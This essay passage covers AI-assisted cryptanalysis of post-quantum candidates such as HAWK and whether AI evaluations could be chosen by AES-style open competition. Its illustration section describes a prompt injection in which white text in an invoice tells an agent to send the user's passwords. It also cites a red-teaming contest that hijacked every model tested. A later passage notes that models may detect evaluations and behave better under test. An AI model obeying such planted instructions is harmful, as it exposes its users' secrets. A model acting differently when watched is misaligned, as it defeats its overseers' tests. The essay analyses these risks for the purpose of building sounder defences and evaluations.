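The post-quantum competition, which began in 2016, is a harder test of open competitions than AES was. It covers public-key methods, which let strangers agree on a key or sign messages. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains why these methods are more fragile than ciphers like AES. Such a cipher can be deliberately messy, but a public-key method needs a tidy mathematical problem that is easy in one direction and hard to reverse without a secret. Few such problems are known, and too few people have studied them for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

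SIKE grew out of a method published in 2011, and Google and Cloudflare had tried it in a large experiment. In July 2022 NIST kept it as one of four candidates for a fourth round because of its small keys. Within weeks, two groups independently found ways to break it. A later program broke the largest version in 11 seconds, although doing so should have required 2²⁵⁶ steps.

HAWK, a signature scheme, entered a separate NIST call for more post-quantum signatures. On May 14, 2026, after an 18-month evaluation, NIST announced in *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) that HAWK and eight other candidates would move to the third round, which it expected to last about two years. In June, Anthropic sent HAWK's designers the attack that ended its candidacy, so Claude Mythos Preview had either found the attack by the time of NIST's announcement or was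 close to finding it.

Earlier research had proved that a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice would allow an attack, but had not shown whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. Claude found one in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, working under a researcher who was not an expert on lattices. One of the AI agents had dismissed the idea as infeasible before another made it work. On the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected effort from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost strength, but would sacrifice some of the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. The designers withdrew HAWK on July 29, the day after Anthropic published the attack.

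Anthropic calls this an expected result, because NIST's process exists to find weaknesses before anyone deploys a scheme. That is largely right, since HAWK was not protecting anyone's data and people were also getting close to breaking it. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, recalls three or four earlier attacks that "came very close". Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of these lines of attack, thinks only a modest step was missing. A human reached similar results later that week, although by then Claude's attack was public.

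But if the missing step was modest, a well-staffed review should have found it. Experts had scrutinized HAWK for two years before Anthropic's attack, by Anthropic's count. Green points out that Claude used well-known tools and just applied them more thoroughly. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) also refuted a separate security claim in HAWK's specification, by exploiting a verification program that hardly checked whether public keys were valid.

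*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) provides some broader evidence on how well the filter works. It tests AI codebreaking on a set of schemes that includes 183 entries from four NIST competitions, leaving out the winners other than AES. Practical attacks are known on 47 of these entries, and NIST had eliminated all of the 47 except SIKE by the end of the second round. That is a good record, though it can only cover flaws that people have found. Each of the five AI models tested broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes for which the researchers knew of no published practical attack. Some of these attacks exploited gaps in a specification, but two models independently recovered the full key of a cipher called SpoC through a design flaw that nobody seems to have reported. Most of the schemes the models broke were rejected entries, which few people had reason to keep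 studying.

The open process worked for HAWK in that publishing the design and waiting gave someone the chance to break it in time. But the case undermines the idea that surviving two rounds of human review is strong evidence of safety. AI can make up for part of the shortage of reviewers, and $100,000 per candidate is little to spend on a standard that may last decades. Some of the results are hard to check, though. Anyone can run the HAWK attack on a computer and see that it works, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that Claude's attack on seven-round AES was correct.

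### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

Open review also depends on people publishing the flaws they find. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose, and they did not publish their methods or the names of the algorithms. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

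Outsiders cannot check any of this. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms in use. But the agency had learned of the discovery through classified channels, and it referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. Nobody has said which algorithms are weak, so the episode is not yet evidence for or against choosing algorithms by competition.

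The obvious precedent is IBM's silence about differential cryptanalysis from 1974. In both cases a company kept an attack secret after talking to the US government, while other people went on using vulnerable methods. IBM concealed that the attack existed, so the designers of other ciphers had no warning. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed much more in 2026, announcing that there was a problem and pointing users to replacements. Their stated aim is to give defenders time, whereas IBM's silence was meant to preserve an American advantage over other countries. Withholding the details can still preserve that advantage, because the NSA, which also breaks codes, knows more about these weaknesses than most of the people who depend on the affected systems.

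It also makes it harder to solve a problem that NIST and the NSA never worked out during the AES competition, which was what to do if the NSA privately knew that a candidate was weak. Now an AI company could have that knowledge too, and NIST might not know to ask the company.

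## Could AI evaluations be standardised in the same way?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Companies, governments and academics have written many, but two laboratories can both report that a model is safe after measuring different things. In an AES-style competition, anyone could submit a test, the organisers would publish the entries, rivals would attack them, and a judge would choose one and explain why. A few people have pointed to NIST's encryption standards as a model for AI, but a detailed plan for such a competition is hard to find.

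### Who has drawn the comparison

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* asks the US government to enlarge the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit within NIST that tests advanced models. In one sentence, it argues that rigorous safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) would "create industry-wide confidence", as NIST's encryption standards did, but it doesn't mention AES or a competition. The omission matters because NIST and its predecessor also issued DES and Dual EC, which produced at least as much suspicion as confidence.

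The fullest case for copying AES concerns cooperation between rival countries. Supporters argue that AES shows openness can win trust even in a field tied to national security, so countries should work openly together on less advanced models and keep tighter control of frontier models, the most capable ones. AES is a poor precedent for that division because the NSA approved it for Top Secret information in 2003, whereas the argument relies partly on the idea that governments used AES for unclassified data and kept other ciphers for their secrets. A better reason to control frontier models more tightly is that publishing one could help an attacker a lot, unlike publishing a cipher. Supporters concede that claims about an AI system are much harder to check than claims about a cipher.

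In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2024) advises caution about governing AI the way the United States governed encryption. The warning is mostly about export controls, so it is not a direct objection to using AES as a model. In 1979 the NSA opened talks with academics, who came to accept that some cryptographic research needed a national security review. That consensus broke down over the next two decades, partly because companies felt shut out of decisions while the controls cost them sales abroad. The controls also led to standards with deliberately weak "export-grade" options, which were still causing security problems in 2023. Vermeer's chapter on encryption does not discuss AES, but the history it describes fits the case for AES quite well. The government lost the trust of outside cryptographers when it restricted their work, and regained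 some of it by asking them to choose a standard.

The closest equivalent to the AES competition is SafeBench, in which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, offered $250,000 in prizes for new benchmarks that assess AI risks. It gave awards to eight entries. This is a sensible way to encourage research, but others still have to decide which of the eight to use.

### What NIST is doing instead

NIST has three relevant programmes, and none of them asks rival designers to compete to produce the best test.

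NIST's "zero drafts" are meant to speed up ordinary standard-setting. NIST says it asks the public which topics to tackle, publishes an outline, turns the comments into a draft, revises it and hands it to a standards body. Under NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing, a private-sector committee that represents the United States would then have to propose the draft to an international committee, which could change it as it liked. NIST would have no more say than a typical contributor, whereas with AES it made the decision itself and had to defend it.

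The outline also does not recommend particular tests, because the field "is developing too rapidly to allow for such standardization at this point". TechNet (2025), a trade group for technology companies, welcomed that choice. Its members have a good practical argument, since a bad compulsory test could waste a lot of effort, but they would also benefit from a standard that let them choose their own tests. At the end of July 2026 the testing standard was still an outline, although NIST had published a full draft of a companion standard on documentation.

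The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST (2026) launched in July, does run tests. Outsiders can submit a model, or supply a task with a dataset that nobody else can access. As a neutral host, NIST runs the models on the hidden data, so that developers cannot train them on the questions, and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme began with one model and three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests. NIST's *FAQs* warn against assuming that a model will do as well on new tasks, and say that a result is not an endorsement. AITE reverses the arrangement in AES, because models compete in public on tests whose contents outsiders cannot inspect. The first tests also measure usefulness rather than safety.

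The third programme departs further from the AES model. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage method for organizations to design assessments for their own needs (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this method with "one-size-fits-all tests". Much of the value of AES came from everyone using the same cipher. If each organization designs its own assessment, the results will be hard to compare, although a hospital and a bank do need to check different things.

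| Programme | What outsiders contribute | What competes | What the public can see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Ciphers, and attacks on them | Ciphers | Designs, attacks and reasons for the choice | One cipher for everyone |
| Zero draft on testing | Comments | Nothing | Outline | A proposal that a committee may change or reject |
| AITE | Datasets and models | Models | Methods and scores, but not test data | A leaderboard |
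| TEVV-Athlon | Comments | Nothing | Draft method | A method that each organization adapts |
| Federal pre-release framework | Models, from AI companies | Nothing | Very little | A government review before release |

The last row is a White House project that is more secretive than DES, which NBS at least published in full. In August 2026 officials briefed leading AI companies on a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad They Won’t Show You What’s In* (2026) quotes reporting that developers may submit a model up to 30 days before release, and that the government will then assess its hacking abilities with a classified benchmark. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities but does not clearly define that term. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) says only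 participating companies will get the details.

A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the records. The government handed over 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration declined in November to produce key documents, despite an agreement with the nonprofit. The secrecy may also defeat the framework's purpose. Semafor found concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

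### An illustration: choosing a test for hidden instructions

AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email, often read documents written by strangers. An attacker can hide an instruction in one of these documents, for example by using white text in an invoice to tell the agent to send the user's passwords to an outside address. Suppose NIST held a competition to choose a standard test of whether a model obeys such instructions.

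An AES-style competition for evaluations would have participants attack the proposed tests, rather than the models as in an earlier contest on hijacking AI agents. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people in that contest made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against every one.

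Each team in the imaginary competition would submit working code, a scoring rule, sample documents, a design rationale and a written method for producing test documents. In the rationale, the team would explain which kinds of attack the test covers and why a good score should mean that a model resists them. The scoring rule would also have to check that the model completed the user's task, because otherwise a model that refused to read any document would get full marks.

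Rivals would then try to break the test by showing that its scores don't mean what its designers say. Any of these findings would count:

- A model scores well but obeys simple hidden instructions of a kind the test claims to cover. Someone could train one on purpose, for example to ignore any sentence containing the word "password".
- A model fails although it resists the attacks in realistic use.
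- Two laboratories test the same model and get results further apart than the stated margin of error.
- Someone works out the secret test documents from the published method and samples.

Simple arithmetic would refute some claims of safety. Suppose a model obeys 2 percent of hidden instructions. An attacker who tries 100 different ones, each with the same independent chance of working, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 percent. Even a perfect score on 500 documents is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.6 percent, which would give the same attacker a 45 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they should do better than this. A team that claimed its test proved safety on the basis of 500 documents should therefore lose the competition.

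In the real contest, attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A test built from attacks on weak models would therefore make strong models look safer than they are. To compare entries, the judges could run an open attack contest alongside the competition and check whether each proposed test ranked the models in the same order as the contest did.

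Choosing the judges would be harder, and an AES-style judge must be able to publish unwelcome results. NIST is the obvious candidate, and CAISI has the expertise. But Gizmodo relayed a report in June 2026 that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. In November, after the centre had become CAISSI, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A panel that included foreign testing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, would be harder for one government to influence. AI companies could submit tests and attack their rivals' tests, but they should not choose the winner, because the choice would affect whose products looked safe.

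### Where AI systems differ from ciphers

AES performs the same operations today as when NIST published it, so 25 years of failed attacks are all evidence that the current cipher is secure. AI companies replace or update their models within months, so last year's result may be weak evidence about this year's model. A standardized test could be run again on each new version. NIST already does something similar for AES, and has checked thousands of products that use it. But AES has one correct output for a given key and message, so a product either implements it correctly or doesn't. A test of whether a model follows instructions hidden in documents gives a failure rate that depends on which attacks the designers thought of, so the test must change as attackers invent new ones. A standard could handle this by fixing the procedure for writing and replacing test documents, and by giving every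 score an expiry date.

AI safety also has no agreed measure like key length. Even capability, which ought to be easier to measure, is hard to reduce to one number. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. But a developer can lower a model's perplexity by training it on text like the test text, and perplexity does not measure how well a model carries out a long task. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, can improve the model's abilities without making it better at predicting text.

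Measures of safety have similar problems. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* proposes a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's safety score in normal use and its score when users try to talk it out of its rules. A model that falls from 99 to 90 has a larger gap than one that falls from 60 to 58, but few people would call the second model safer.

Still, NIST chose AES without reducing its criteria to a single score. A competition can work without one perfect measure if the judges explain how they weighed several imperfect ones. Cryptographers did agree on a definition of failure. A cipher counted as broken if someone found an attack faster than brute-force search, even if the attack was far from practical. AI researchers would have to agree on a similar definition before a competition began. The list of ways to break a test is an attempt at one for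 a single narrow problem. The need for such agreement is a strong reason to begin with narrow tests.

Publishing an AI test creates a problem that AES never had. Developers can train a model on the test, deliberately or by accident, and the model's score is then no longer very informative. The best solution is to publish the methods and criteria but keep the test items secret, much as a cipher is public while its key is secret. AITE already works roughly this way. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, drew the same distinction when criticizing the White House framework in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), arguing that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

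A key is easier to replace than a set of test items, though, because anyone can generate a new key instantly. Good items take work to write, and a new batch may be easier or harder than the last. Outsiders also can't check items for mistakes while they are secret, but evaluators could publish each batch after retiring it. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer could record the questions as they arrive, so a batch may stay secret for only one use.

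Holding back items does not stop a model from recognizing that it is in a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. A model might behave better during a test without anyone having intended it, and developers have reported signs that recent models can tell when they are being evaluated, which a cipher cannot do. The competition could add another way to break a test, which would be to show that a model can tell test documents from real ones more often than chance when the two are mixed. Cryptographers similarly count it as a flaw if anyone can distinguish a cipher's output from random data. A test that passed would need to be checked again with each more capable model.

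Some tests shouldn't be public. Evaluators checking whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may need questions and answers that would themselves help someone build one. The Federation of American Scientists memo predicts that some evaluations will use data on nuclear weapon design. The government could let a few cleared experts inspect such a test, but a similar panel for Skipjack persuaded few people. Publishing the general method and the reviewers' qualifications would help somewhat. But strangers mostly couldn't attack these tests openly, as they did the AES candidates, and those attacks did the most to earn trust in AES.

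The remaining difficulty is time. NIST took almost five years from announcement to final standard, and it could draw on an established research community, which Berson lists as one of four reasons for its success. AI testing is less settled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, notes that AI standards often trail the products they cover, and that there is no shared method for measuring whether they achieve their goals.

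A narrow competition could move faster. The hijacking contest shows that hundreds of people will attack AI systems if someone organizes the event, and AI models can now do some of the reviewing, as one did with HAWK. NIST could also choose a test for one year and then reopen the contest, since replacing a test is much easier than replacing a cipher built into millions of devices. But Bernstein complained that reviewers in cryptographic competitions had too little time even over several years. A one-year contest would give them less, and companies might release many models based on a bad test before anyone replaced it.
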